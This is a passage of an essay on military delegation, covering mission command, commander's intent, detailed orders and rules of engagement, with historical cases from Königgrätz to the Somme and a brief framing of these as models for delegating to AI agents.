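# Mission command, commander's intent and rules of engagement as models for delegated authority

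## How armed forces delegate: intent, detailed orders and rules of engagement

Armed forces put authority at the top of a hierarchy and most of the action at the bottom, so every commander has to delegate, in one of two main ways. Under mission command, the commander states the task and its purpose, and the subordinate chooses the method. Under detailed command, the commander prescribes how, when and where the subordinate acts. In either case, rules of engagement (ROE) limit when, against whom and how the force may use its weapons. People who deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act using software tools, now face a similar choice. They can give the agent a goal, write it a set of rules, or make it ask before it acts. Armed forces have been making that choice for much longer and have left a record of the results.

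### Who knows what

A captain at a river can see the water level, the state of the road and the enemy on the far bank. The general thirty kilometres back cannot, but knows why the river matters, what the neighbouring units are about to do and where the artillery will fire in the next hour. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the service's main manual on the subject, starts from the view that nobody in a battle knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of them. (The manual, numbered ADP 6-0 and dated 31 July 2019, appears to be still in force. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from a data team at US Army Europe and Africa, lists that edition as of 20 March 2026.)

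Radio reports give a distant commander some, but not all, of what a witness knows. The US Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (*MCDP 6*, 1996) gives several reasons. A witness has a sense of how reliable the information is, but that sense is rarely conveyed in a report. The witness also notices more than there is time to pass on, and each person who relays the report distorts and delays it a little. However, a witness's close view is also narrow, and an officer absorbed in one riverbank can lose sight of the whole operation. The corps still lists the manual as current, though its remarks on technology are dated.

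The manual borrows its classification of the possible responses from the military historian Martin van Creveld. An organisation that has less information than its task requires can process more information, or it can rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less. Detailed command relies on processing more information. The headquarters gathers what it can, works out a plan and issues instructions. Mission command reduces the information needed, because a subordinate who is free to decide on the spot does not have to send the facts up the chain and wait for an answer.

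Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. This gives cautious commanders a reason to keep decisions to themselves. The US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) warns that holding commanders accountable for things reasonably beyond their control encourages them to protect themselves by withholding authority, and the habit can spread through a whole command.

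### Mission command and its conditions

The US Army describes mission command as a way of commanding that gives subordinates the power to decide and act for themselves, as far as the situation allows. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* describes it as centralised intent and decentralised execution. The US Air Force says that commanders direct "what" and "why", and subordinate commanders devise "how". The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. In Britain, the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991* includes among its principles a responsibility to act to achieve the superior's intent, so a British officer who does nothing because no orders have arrived may be failing in a duty.

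These armies all treat mission command as a method that works only when certain conditions are already in place. Four of the US Army's seven principles for it are conditions of this kind.

- **Competence.** Subordinates need the training and experience to choose a sound method. Commanders assess this continually, and the assessment governs how far they trust a subordinate with a loosely worded order.
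- **Mutual trust.** The commander has to believe that the subordinate will use the freedom well. The subordinate has to believe that the commander will stand behind an honest mistake.
- **Shared understanding.** Both need roughly the same picture of the situation and the same professional vocabulary. The manual calls this understanding perishable. It takes time to build, and people lose it if they stop talking.
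- **Risk acceptance.** The commander accepts that some decisions will turn out badly and, ideally, says beforehand how much risk is tolerable. The US Air Force adds that subordinates cannot accept more risk than their superior allows.

The remaining three principles, which put the method into practice, are the commander's intent, the mission order and disciplined initiative. NATO's senior doctrine publication, *AJP-01*, also calls for commanders to give subordinates enough resources for the job, and for subordinates to tell the commander what they plan to do. Authority has to fit the job as well. According to the Air Force, a subordinate with too little authority may be tempted to overstep it, and one with too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

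### The intent and the mission order

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In the US Army version it may have three parts:

- the *purpose*, which is the broader reason for the operation and connects it to what the next commander up is trying to do;
- the *key tasks*, which are the things the force as a whole must accomplish, such as controlling a piece of ground, and which are not assignments to any particular unit;
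- the *end state*, which is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over, described in terms of friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

The commander writes the intent personally and delivers it face to face where possible, so that subordinates can question it. If it runs past a brief paragraph, it is probably too long. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without consulting the written order. The intent sets both the aim and the limits of a subordinate's initiative. An officer may depart from the plan, but only in ways that serve the stated purpose.

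The manual prints an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, get as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign, left Sherman to execute the work "in your own way", and asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman agreed in a reply dated six days later and undertook to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant could tell from this, before anyone had marched, that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

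The US Army treats a mission order as a way of writing orders along these lines, not as a separate type of document. NATO describes a mission as having five parts (who, what, when, where and why) and leaves the "how" to the commander who receives it. The "why" stays useful longest. Drawing on a Marine Corps manual of the time, Straight (1996) wrote in *Commander's Intent* that events may make the original task obsolete, but the intent should remain valid as a guide.

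### When a subordinate may depart from the order

Under mission command, the US Army expects subordinates to follow the order and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. They then have a duty to act, which the manual calls disciplined initiative. They must judge whether the action would further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

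Whether the subordinate asks first then depends on urgency. If there is time, the subordinate reports the new situation and recommends a course of action, so that the commander can consider the effect on other units and send support. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who sees an opportunity about to vanish, must depart from the order and report when able. An officer who is unsure whether to call or to act should act, provided the action stays within the intent. The manual also recommends a middle course as a habit, in which subordinates announce what they are about to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it.

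The manual's main example is the American parachute drop on Sicily on the night of 9–10 July 1943, which was meant to form a buffer ahead of a seaborne landing. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups, many of only a few men, attacked whatever German or Italian positions they found nearby, cut communication lines and blocked roads. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The troops knew the purpose of the drop, and in that situation almost any attack on the enemy's rear served it. Officers who depart from an order can rarely judge so easily what will serve its purpose, and an army will naturally pick successes for its own manual.

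Practice has also been more centralised than doctrine recommends. The US Air Force concedes that its operations were centralised "at all levels" over the last few decades, even though its doctrine praised decentralisation. It now expects enemies to jam or cut its communications, and gives that as a reason to decentralise.

### Detailed command and its uses

In what the US Marine Corps calls detailed command and control, the commander "holds a tight rein". Orders are long and explicit, require strict obedience and leave few decisions to the people carrying them out. Information travels up to the one person with authority to decide, and instructions travel back down. This arrangement is slow, copes badly with sudden change and works poorly when communication between levels is cut. According to the Corps's manual, organisations in which people distrust one another tend to drift toward it.

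The Air Force gives an example of the harm this delay can do. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery was shelling French troops serving with the United Nations near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help. Their crews had the means and the local information to strike, but they needed approval from the UN Secretary-General's special representative, who took several hours to decide while seeking a political solution. Approval came at midnight on the 13th. The mission was then cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and difficulty finding the targets again. By that time, many French soldiers had been injured.

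Every service still keeps detailed command for some jobs, most clearly those that need close timing between units. The US Army's examples are breaching a defended obstacle with several arms together, crossing a river and landing troops by helicopter. If artillery is to stop firing on a hillside at the minute the infantry reach it, an infantry officer who finds a better route and arrives early walks into friendly shells. Even excellent local judgement does not help, because safety depends on everyone doing the expected thing at the expected time. The Marine Corps also keeps detailed command for procedural or technical tasks.

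The US Marine Corps advises leaders to delegate more to people who are experienced, motivated and willing to take responsibility, and to direct the others more closely. Untrained troops who receive only a purpose may not know how to achieve it. But close direction tends to produce subordinates who depend on their leader and lack initiative, so they will need close direction again the next time.

Most orders mix the two styles. The US Army gives the example of a helicopter assault, in which the flight and landing need exact synchronisation but the fighting on the ground afterwards needs much less detail. Straight found a similar mixture in the air forces of the 1990s, where a central staff assigned missions to units as small as a pair of fighters and often named the exact targets, but left the techniques to the people planning and leading the flight. The Marine Corps describes the two styles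 as ends of a spectrum and says that no commander relies on either alone. It judges that detailed command suits particular tasks, while the overall conduct of a war calls for mission command. This is the considered opinion of an organisation with long experience, supported in its manual by argument and history but not by a measured comparison of the two styles.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) serve a different purpose from either kind of order. NATO defines them as guidance and directives that set "the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner for the use of force". They also cover behaviour that another state might take as provocation. ROE can be stricter than the law of armed conflict but cannot permit what it forbids.

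Senior authorities keep control of the rules of engagement (ROE). The North Atlantic Council, which includes all member governments, authorises the ROE for a NATO operation and keeps the power to change them. A commander at any level may request a change that the assigned task requires by sending a justification up the chain of command. US forces follow standing rules by default and add supplemental measures for particular operations.

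Under NATO doctrine, individuals and units have an inherent right to defend themselves against an attack or an imminent attack, and the ROE do not limit that right. US forces call an attack or other use of force a *hostile act* and the threat of an imminent one *hostile intent*, and either can trigger self-defence. A soldier who has come under fire knows that a hostile act has taken place, but recognising hostile intent means judging what somebody is about to do. The soldier often has only seconds to judge a stranger in a car or a blip on a screen, and can see a threat where there is none or miss a real one.

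In a coalition, troops' authority to use force can vary by country. Some NATO members do not allow deadly force to protect property, for example, so two contingents guarding the same fuel depot may have different powers. Governments may also add their own restrictions, known as national caveats. NATO asks them to declare these early because they affect which troops a commander can assign to which tasks.

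ROE govern when soldiers may use force but do not state the mission. Under NATO's procedure, a commander requests changes to the ROE to carry out a task assigned separately. ROE can therefore accompany a detailed order or a mission order equally well. They can still affect the choice between the two, because the US Army lists ROE, along with legal and ethical ambiguity, among the factors a commander should weigh when deciding how tightly to control a subordinate.

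### An order to hold a bridge

An invented case shows how the pieces fit. A brigade is moving its supply column west through a town and needs until 18:00 to get the last truck clear. Enemy armoured vehicles are approaching from the east, on the other side of a river. A battalion commander sends one company, about 120 soldiers under a captain, to hold the road bridge. As a detailed order, the instruction might read:

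> Move at 05:30 by the mill road. 1 Platoon occupies the mill, 2 Platoon the church, 3 Platoon the embankment behind them. Place both anti-tank teams at the mill, covering the bridge. Open fire when the first enemy vehicle reaches the middle of the span. Report every hour. Stay in position until 18:00.

As a mission order, it might read:

> Your company holds the road bridge from 06:30 to 18:00 in order to keep enemy vehicles away from the supply column. This is my intent. The purpose is to get the column through the town intact. The key tasks are to stop enemy vehicles crossing the river and to keep the road west open. The end state is that, at 18:00, the column is clear, no enemy vehicle is on the west bank, and the company is fit to move.

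At 13:00 a lookout in the church tower sees the enemy vehicles turn north, towards a farm bridge two kilometres upstream. Nobody had marked the bridge on the map, and it looks strong enough to carry them.

A captain with the detailed order has no instruction that covers this. Obeying the order to the letter would mean keeping all three platoons where they are, with both anti-tank teams aimed at a bridge the enemy is no longer using, and including the farm bridge in the 14:00 report. A sensible captain would call at once, but the battalion commander would still have to make the decision, working from a description over the radio. The US Army would not accept the letter of the order as an excuse, because it expects initiative even in a tightly controlled operation once the orders have stopped making sense. There is still a case for staying put. The battalion commander knows where every platoon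 is and may already have told the artillery to shell the riverbank to the north at 13:30. If so, a platoon that the captain had sent upstream without asking would be in the area being shelled.

With the mission order, the captain can work out that holding the road bridge is no longer enough. The order names one bridge, but its purpose is to protect the column, and the first key task mentions the river, not the bridge. If the radio works, the captain tells battalion that 3 Platoon and one anti-tank team are leaving for the farm bridge unless someone objects, which gives the battalion commander a chance to stop the artillery. If the radio is dead and the vehicles are ten minutes away, the captain sends them anyway and accepts the risk of not knowing about the artillery. The intent also rules out leaving the road bridge empty, which would open one crossing in order to close another, and chasing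 the enemy across the river, which would do nothing for the column.

The captain has explosives and could blow up the farm bridge while still satisfying every line of the intent. The brigade may plan to come back across the river the next day and badly want that bridge, but the captain could not learn this from the order. A phrase in the end state about keeping the crossings usable would have settled the matter, but the battalion commander did not know the farm bridge existed and had no particular reason to include one.

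Now the battalion commander adds rules of engagement:

> You may fire on enemy troops and military vehicles. Do not fire on civilians or civilian vehicles unless they commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. Do not destroy any bridge without brigade's approval. Nothing here limits your right of self-defence.

Under the detailed order, these rules allow the company to shoot at the enemy vehicles if it can reach them, but they give the captain neither a reason nor permission to leave the assigned positions. Under the mission order, 3 Platoon goes upstream and applies the same rules there. The platoon may fire on the armoured vehicles as they approach the farm bridge. If a family on a tractor gets there first, the soldiers may block the road but may not shoot. If a civilian truck speeds up toward them and ignores their signals, the platoon commander has a few seconds to decide whether the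 driver has hostile intent or is frightened.

The captain may not use the explosives unless brigade agrees. The captain can ask by radio, and the people who know about tomorrow's plans can answer. If the radio is dead, the rule still applies, even though blowing up the bridge would serve the captain's purpose, and 3 Platoon has to stop the vehicles with one anti-tank team.

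## Prussian and German commanders acting on intent, 1866 to 1914

Mission command descends from a German practice called *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, a task or mission. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, dates the word's first appearance in German military writing to the 1890s, so the Prussian officers of 1866 and 1870 did not use it. But they already faced the problem that the practice addressed, which was how to direct armies too large and too far apart for one man to see.

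### Moltke's problem

Frederick the Great could watch most of his battles from a hill in the eighteenth century, but the armies of Helmuth von Moltke, who took over the Prussian General Staff in 1857, were too big for that. They had to march on separate roads to avoid congestion and running out of food, and then come together to fight. Moltke could not count on the telegraph in enemy country. He also distrusted it, because governments in London and Paris had used it to interfere with their generals in the Crimean War.

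Moltke set out his principles of command in the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, which *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) treats as a founding text. He wrote that a commander should order no more than is absolutely necessary. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding the detail it needs. Moltke thought it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when none could reach him, but he also thought an officer usually does most good by carrying out his superior's will.

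This worked only if officers who could not talk to each other reasoned alike, and the army spent decades trying to train officers who did. A royal order of 1858 warned generals that interfering too early stopped their subordinates from learning independence. The war academy and the General Staff gave senior officers and their advisers a common education. The drill regulations of 1888 extended the method to companies by directing battalion commanders to give each company a mission and step in only when it had plainly misunderstood. The 1906 regulations obliged an officer to disobey or alter an order that events had overtaken, provided he reported it and took full responsibility. They also rated inaction as a worse fault than choosing the wrong action.

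The General Staff taught the same lesson through history. In 1864 Prince Friedrich Karl attacked a fortified Danish river crossing at Missunde a day early and failed, with nearly 200 casualties. Although Moltke had already judged the crossing very difficult, his staff published the attack as an example of enterprising spirit. Sonnenberger concludes that they wanted officers to act without fear of being judged in hindsight. An officer trained on such cases would have learned that attacking was safe for his career, but much less about when to hold back.

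### Königgrätz, 1866

In the war against Austria, Moltke sent three armies into Bohemia by separate routes. On the evening of 2 July 1866, patrols from Prince Friedrich Karl's First Army found Austrian troops near Königgrätz. He took them for a large part of the Austrian army and decided to attack in the morning. At 21:30 he sent a messenger to ask Second Army, under Crown Prince Frederick William, for any help it could spare, and soon afterwards he sent an aide to wake the king and Moltke.

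Moltke concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that First Army would fail if it attacked alone. He let the attack go ahead but changed its purpose to pinning the Austrians from the front while the Crown Prince's Second Army struck their right flank. The telegraph to Second Army was out, according to Wikipedia's *Battle of Königgrätz*, so two officers rode twenty miles through the night with the order and delivered it at 04:00. Second Army reached the flank and decided the battle.

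In Sonnenberger's account, which follows the General Staff's published case study, the Crown Prince marched to Königgrätz because royal headquarters told him to, not on his own judgement, though the battle often appears as an early triumph of Auftragstaktik. History of War's *Battle of Sadowa or Königgrätz, 3 July 1866* describes how Moltke had earlier forbidden him to move to the west bank of the Elbe, partly to keep him available to attack the Austrian right.

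Albert von Bonin, who commanded a corps in Second Army, received a letter that told him of the plan and allowed him to advance before his superior's orders arrived. He waited for the orders anyway, and his troops did not move until 09:30. A lower-ranking commander, Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards, took the initiative. He marched his division toward the sound of the guns without waiting for orders and, around noon, relieved Prussian troops who were close to defeat in a wood called the Swiepwald. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. Alvensleben's decision carried little risk for the wider plan, because it only brought his division sooner to the battlefield Second Army was heading for.

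### Spicheren, 1870

Four years later, at the start of the war with France, Moltke again wanted two armies to strike together. Second Army would hold the French in front, and First Army, under Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, would come round their flank. In his order of 3 August, Moltke told Steinmetz where to assemble and that he intended "combined action of both armies". He planned to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August, according to Weapons and Warfare, and had assigned the roads around Saarbrücken to Second Army.

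Steinmetz took his army straight there instead. On 6 August, German cavalry found French troops on the heights near Spicheren and mistook them for a rearguard covering a retreat. Prussian commanders attacked, partly because they needed the heights to protect their river crossing. Other commanders heard the firing and marched toward it, as they had been trained to do. That habit had brought help to a battle Moltke wanted at Königgrätz, but at Spicheren it drew more and more troops into one he had not planned.

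The Prussians won, but they lost two men for every man the French lost. Steinmetz's columns blocked Second Army's roads and cut its leading troops off from its main body, and Moltke lost his chance to encircle the French near the border.

Moltke responded by taking back some of the freedom he had given. From then on, only royal headquarters could assign roads and directions of march to First and Second Armies. Third Army continued to receive general directives, and Moltke restored the other two armies' freedom once the French were in retreat. Steinmetz became cautious and tried to keep some independence by concealing his headquarters' location. He still attacked too early at Gravelotte on 18 August, before the decisive flanking attack had begun, and his men suffered heavy losses. In its case study of his conduct, the General Staff criticised little except the hidden headquarters.

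### François in East Prussia, August 1914

When the First World War began, Germany sent seven armies west and left Eighth Army, under Maximilian von Prittwitz, to defend East Prussia against two Russian armies. Eighth Army was to let the Russians come deep into the province, where a chain of lakes would keep their armies apart, and then beat them one at a time. Prittwitz ordered Hermann von François, who commanded I Corps, to defend Königsberg.

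François instead attacked the Russian First Army at the border. He knew what forces he faced, but Prittwitz's army headquarters learned of the battle only when the corps artillery asked for more ammunition. François won, and nobody punished him.

Three days later Prittwitz fought the same Russian army at Gumbinnen. When he heard that the Russian Second Army had also crossed the frontier, he panicked and announced a retreat behind the Vistula. Paul von Hindenburg and his chief of staff, Erich Ludendorff, replaced him and turned on the Second Army. François again followed his own judgement, delaying an attack until Ludendorff had urged him twice. The Germans then encircled the Russians in the battle they named Tannenberg.

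The victory makes it hard to judge what harm François's disobedience did. He fought forward when the plan depended on drawing the enemy in, and for a time his superior made decisions with a false idea of what I Corps was doing. Sonnenberger observes that armies have tended to judge such departures from orders by their results, which gives the next officer no guidance when deciding whether to obey.

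### Hentsch and the Marne, September 1914

The campaign in the west needed much closer coordination than Moltke's wars had. Three armies on the German right wing had to wheel through Belgium and northern France on a tight timetable while staying in touch with one another. Moltke's nephew, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, directed them from Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from First Army. Edmonds (1922), in *The Scapegoat of the Battle of the Marne, 1914*, puts the delay on wireless messages at eight to twelve hours. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* adds that headquarters had a single transmitter for all seven German armies in the west and that signals from the Eiffel Tower often drowned it out.

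On 2 September the younger Moltke ordered Alexander von Kluck's First Army to follow behind Karl von Bülow's Second Army and guard the flank facing Paris, while the Germans pushed the French away to the southeast. When the order arrived, Kluck was already ahead of Bülow and had troops across the Marne. He decided he could serve the order's purpose better by pressing on, and informed headquarters. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, considers this a proper use of Auftragstaktik. But the French had assembled a new army at Paris, and it attacked Kluck's flank. When he turned west to fight it, a gap of about 50 kilometres opened between his army and Bülow's, and the British advanced into it.

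By 8 September Moltke had heard nothing from either army for two days. He sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence officer on his staff, to visit five army headquarters by car and gave him his instructions orally. Accounts differ on whether Hentsch could decide that a retreat was needed or could act only once one had begun. According to a memorandum that Ludendorff signed in 1917, after an inquiry, Hentsch was to bring back a clear picture and could issue binding orders to close the gap only if the right wing had already begun to retreat. Hentsch wrote that he had full powers to order a general retreat "in case of necessity". Moltke's operations chief, Gerhard Tappen, recalled that the discussion before Hentsch left had stressed holding on, but he did not say that this was part of the instructions.

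Hentsch spent the night at Bülow's headquarters. Sonnenberger, relying on the historian Holger Herwig, writes that Hentsch told Bülow about his powers and argued that both armies should withdraw. They concluded that Second Army could hold if First Army fell back and covered its flank. The next morning, after Hentsch had left, reconnaissance showed more enemy troops moving into the gap, and Bülow ordered a retreat. Ludendorff recorded that Bülow decided this independently, but Bülow wrote that he had acted in agreement with the representative of supreme headquarters. If Bülow was right, Hentsch had helped bring about the retreat that gave him authority over First Army.

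Hentsch reached First Army around midday and spoke to its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl. Neither man sent for Kluck, who was only metres away. According to First Army's war diary, Kuhl objected that the army was in the middle of an attack. Hentsch answered that Second Army was exhausted and its retreat irrevocable, invoked his full powers and drew the new lines on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Hentsch reported less resistance. He wrote that Kuhl greeted him in the village street by saying that First Army could not stay if Second Army went back, and later admitted that First Army would be in no state to help Bülow the next day. Hentsch also noted that the staff had written the diary entry a day late. According to Sonnenberger, Hentsch passed on Bülow's description of Second Army as "burned to cinder" but not Bülow's earlier view that it could hold if First Army protected its flank.

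First Army retreated, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory in the west. Many Germans blamed Hentsch, and a rumour spread that the army had shot him. Ludendorff's memorandum cleared him of exceeding his instructions and left historians to decide whether the retreat had been necessary. Edmonds, a retired British general who enjoyed mocking the German staff, thought the retreat had saved the Germans from something worse. They were short of ammunition, had enemies on both flanks and could expect no reinforcements before 13 September.

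Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) relates that the American general Peyton C. March was amazed that senior commanders had obeyed Hentsch, an unknown lieutenant colonel "far exceeding his authority". Edmonds found it less strange. Since 1870, custom had allowed staff officers from supreme headquarters to give orders in their chief's name, and Kuhl, with 22 years on the General Staff, knew both the custom and Hentsch. Their shared training made Kuhl readier to accept authority for which the only evidence was Hentsch's memory of a conversation. He might have waited most of a day for headquarters in Luxembourg to confirm it by wireless.

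### The dispute over the German record

Sonnenberger blames the failure of 1914 mainly on the army's neglect of the command arrangements that Auftragstaktik needed. The army had no headquarters between Moltke and his seven armies, although Bülow had authority over Kluck for ten days in August. Its doctrine relieved units in battle of the duty to keep reporting, and commanders saw little reason to keep Moltke or their neighbours informed. They also disagreed about the aim. Kluck was trying to outflank the whole Allied line, while Bülow wanted to trap the armies in front of him. Sonnenberger, a German officer, finds that restraining such commanders was harder than encouraging them to act.

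Historians disagree about how widely the German army practised this style, and Stahel sets out the main positions. Robert Citino describes an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945. Stephan Leistenschneider traces the practice to the reforms of 1858 and finds a long dispute over it. Opponents such as Wilhelm von Scherff wanted binding, standard procedures because they doubted that scattered units under independent leaders could concentrate their fire in an attack. Sigismund von Schlichting argued that modern firepower had already forced troops to spread out, so officers could not control them tightly. The 1888 regulations favoured Schlichting, but the dispute lasted into the new century. Some officers were also reluctant to act independently. On the eve of Gravelotte, General August von Goeben wrote that he had to keep telling his subordinate generals to act for themselves.

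Marco Sigg examined what commanders did in practice between 1869 and 1945. In three German divisions of the Second World War, he found little independent action at the lower levels, where radios and commanders who led from the front allowed close supervision. A training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. The three divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so they may not be typical. Sigg found that senior commanders, by contrast, often went beyond their orders or contradicted the intent behind them, which he attributes partly to ambition and rivalry. Steinmetz resembles these senior commanders more than the kind of commander the regulations called for.

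Sigg also warns against equating the old practice with modern mission command. The German army before 1945 valued Auftragstaktik only because it helped win battles, whereas today's German army also ties it to law, ethics and the idea of the soldier as a citizen. A writer in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, complains that Australia adopted the method without the German freedom to vary or ignore an order. According to Sonnenberger, the German tradition also lets a commander who cannot reach his superior go outside the intent itself, either to seize an opportunity the superior never imagined or to keep his unit from being destroyed for little gain. This freedom, only partly written down, goes beyond the US Army's disciplined initiative, and American doctrine of 2012 did not spell it out.

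## Detailed orders on the first day of the Somme, 1916

On 1 July 1916 the British army attacked German trenches near the river Somme, in northern France, and lost more men than on any other day in its history. The infantry advanced on a timetable, under instructions that covered even the contents of their packs. Some writers on command treat the day as proof that detailed orders can do harm.

The British Expeditionary Force (BEF), Britain's army on the Western Front, had grown from about 100,000 men in August 1914 to 1.5 million, many of them wartime volunteers. Its commander-in-chief, Sir Douglas Haig, had agreed to a joint offensive with the French, who needed relief from a German assault at Verdun. Sir Henry Rawlinson's Fourth Army would make the main British attack, while part of Third Army made a diversion at Gommecourt, at the northern end of the attack.

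### Orders for the attack

Rawlinson planned a five-day bombardment, which bad weather extended to a week. He expected the guns to cut the barbed wire and wreck the defences, so the infantry could walk over and occupy what remained.

Haig's headquarters had set out the infantry's method in a training pamphlet dated 8 May, a copy of which survives in the Australian War Memorial's *Sir John Monash, Personal Files Book 12*. Each attacking unit was to have a limited objective and capture it "at all costs". The men were to advance above ground in successive lines, spaced two or three paces apart within each line, so that each new line would carry forward any line that had stalled. The staff had concluded from earlier attacks that one line usually failed to take a trench and that three or more usually succeeded.

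Further orders governed movement and equipment. Perdue (2026), in *‘Lions Led by Donkeys’*, describes men carrying 60 pounds of equipment at a fixed pace of 100 yards every two minutes, while the artillery moved from one target to the next on a timetable. According to *Haig versus Rawlinson* (2006), a study for British officers touring the battlefield, Haig's headquarters went into immense detail about how armies and corps should fight, including the number of sandbags each man should carry.

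In May, Fourth Army also issued a booklet of Tactical Notes warning that criticism of superiors and their orders would rebound on the critic. *Haig versus Rawlinson* cites the warning as evidence that the BEF could not decentralise. The warning looks more ordinary in context. In a Great War Forum thread with posts by tumbi1 and phil andrade (2016), a member who had the full text pointed out that it concerned officers who weakened their own authority by criticising their superiors in front of their men. tumbi1 was unconvinced, and mentioned a Brigadier-General Kentish, who was attacked as a critic after he pointed out mistakes when Fourth Army asked for comments during the battle.

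According to the May pamphlet, the staff prescribed so much because officers and men no longer had the long training that would let them act soundly in unexpected situations, and had grown used to "deliberate action based on precise and detailed orders". The staff did try to teach some initiative, but only for getting a stalled attack moving again. They told divisions to rehearse attacks that failed, so that commanders could practise making rapid decisions on the spot, and they wanted a private soldier to take charge if no officer or sergeant was left. Once launched, troops had to push on to the final objective, and nobody in the front line could decide to stop the attack.

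### From the bombardment to the casualty lists

At 7:30 a.m. the British guns shifted their fire to targets further back and the infantry climbed out of their trenches. German machine-gunners came up from dugouts that Perdue puts at 20 to 40 feet deep, and in many places they found the British held up in front of uncut wire. German shells broke the telephone lines, and runners died or arrived late, so many battalion commanders lost touch with their brigades for hours. Some brigades kept sending waves of men because nobody at the rear knew what had happened to the earlier ones.

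The British suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead. Along the northern part of the front, they gained almost nothing that they could keep. Conan Doyle (1918), in *British Campaign 1916*, published during the war, called the attack between Gommecourt and Beaumont Hamel a "complete failure". In the south, however, British troops captured Mametz and Montauban and advanced about a mile. They had trained under the same pamphlet and worked to the same kind of timetable as the troops in the north.

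The plan depended on the bombardment, and by 30 June Rawlinson had reason to doubt that it had worked. According to *Haig versus Rawlinson*, the evidence available to him showed that his guns had failed to subdue the German artillery and that a considerable proportion of the dugouts were intact, so he knew that many defenders and most of their guns had probably survived. The sources disagree about the wire. Perdue writes that intelligence officers reported uncut wire in several sectors and that headquarters played the reports down. *Haig versus Rawlinson* says that Rawlinson had grounds for believing the wire-cutting had generally succeeded, and attributes the mistake to poor intelligence.

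He attacked anyway, without changing the plan. An earlier version of Haig's policy would have given him a reason to wait. *Lethal Dialectic* (Farrell-Vinay, 2024), a doctoral thesis on how the BEF planned its battles, cites Edmonds's later official history. According to that history, Haig had said that the assault should be delayed until the guns had sufficiently destroyed the defences. Haig later explained that it need wait only until the armies were as strong as possible, the troops trained and the ammunition adequate. All three conditions concern the British side, so an army could meet them while the German dugouts were still intact.

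Calling off the attack would have been hard, since Haig had promised the French a date and wanted it changed only in exceptional circumstances. But the commanders had just postponed the attack because of the weather, so they could have delayed it again.

The Germans also had plenty of warning. The historian Hugh Sebag-Montefiore, writing for the National Army Museum, cites British prisoners who talked, an intercepted good-luck message from Rawlinson, and a huge mine near Beaumont Hamel that the local corps commander chose to explode ten minutes before the assault.

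### Haig and Rawlinson

Haig and Rawlinson never agreed on what the battle was for. Rawlinson favoured what he called "bite and hold", in which his troops would seize a piece of the German line, dig in, and let the enemy suffer the heavier losses trying to retake it. He admitted this would push the Germans back only very slowly. Haig wanted to break through the trenches, fight in the open and send cavalry to Bapaume, a town well behind the German lines.

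In Rawlinson's first plan, of April 1916, the infantry would attack on a front of about 20,000 yards and advance only 1,000 to 2,000 yards. Haig overruled him and doubled the distance to the first objective. The same guns now had about twice as much trench to hit, and *Haig versus Rawlinson* calculates that this halved the intensity of the bombardment. At Neuve Chapelle in March 1915, a short, concentrated BEF bombardment had cut the wire and destroyed many of the trenches. The original plan would have brought down more fire than that, but the revised plan did not. It also left too few guns to shell the German artillery, which still had 598 field guns and 246 heavier ones on 1 July.

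Haig gave way on the length of the bombardment. He had wanted five or six hours of "hurricane" fire, to keep some surprise, but Rawlinson insisted on several days. The final plan therefore combined the deep objectives Haig wanted, which spread the shells too thinly, with Rawlinson's long bombardment, which showed the Germans where to expect an attack.

Farrell-Vinay's figures show how different this was from Neuve Chapelle, where the planners had allowed fewer than one 6-inch shell for every ten yards of trench, all fired within half an hour. On the Somme they allowed about 18, spread over five days. That is more than twenty times as many shells, at roughly a tenth of the hourly rate. A garrison in deep shelters can endure such a slow bombardment and come up when it stops.

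Farrell-Vinay is less inclined to blame Haig, and argues that apart from the timing, Haig's changes "merely amplified" Rawlinson's outline. Rawlinson had made errors of his own. He had measured the front in a straight line, but the trenches he meant to attack from ran for more than 25,000 yards. He also didn't send his corps commanders their first planning document, a three-page memorandum with a map, until 5 June, less than four weeks before the attack. Although the orders went into detail about sandbags, the generals who had to write the corps plans had no clear written guidance from Fourth Army until then.

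Accounts differ on why Rawlinson gave in. Sebag-Montefiore thinks he felt unable to oppose Haig, who had saved his career in 1915 after Rawlinson blamed a junior general for his own mistake at Neuve Chapelle. That is hard to reconcile with his stubbornness over the length of the bombardment. Farrell-Vinay suggests that Rawlinson had learned to agree with Haig on paper and then do as he liked. Rawlinson's handling of the cavalry fits this. Only one of the 61 paragraphs in the two plans he submitted covered them, and on 27 June their commander, Sir Hubert Gough, complained that he was unsure of both his position and his objectives.

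Haig wanted to break through and Rawlinson wanted to bite and hold, so a captain who had received only a statement of purpose would have had to choose between hurrying forward and stopping to dig.

### Whether rigidity caused the disaster

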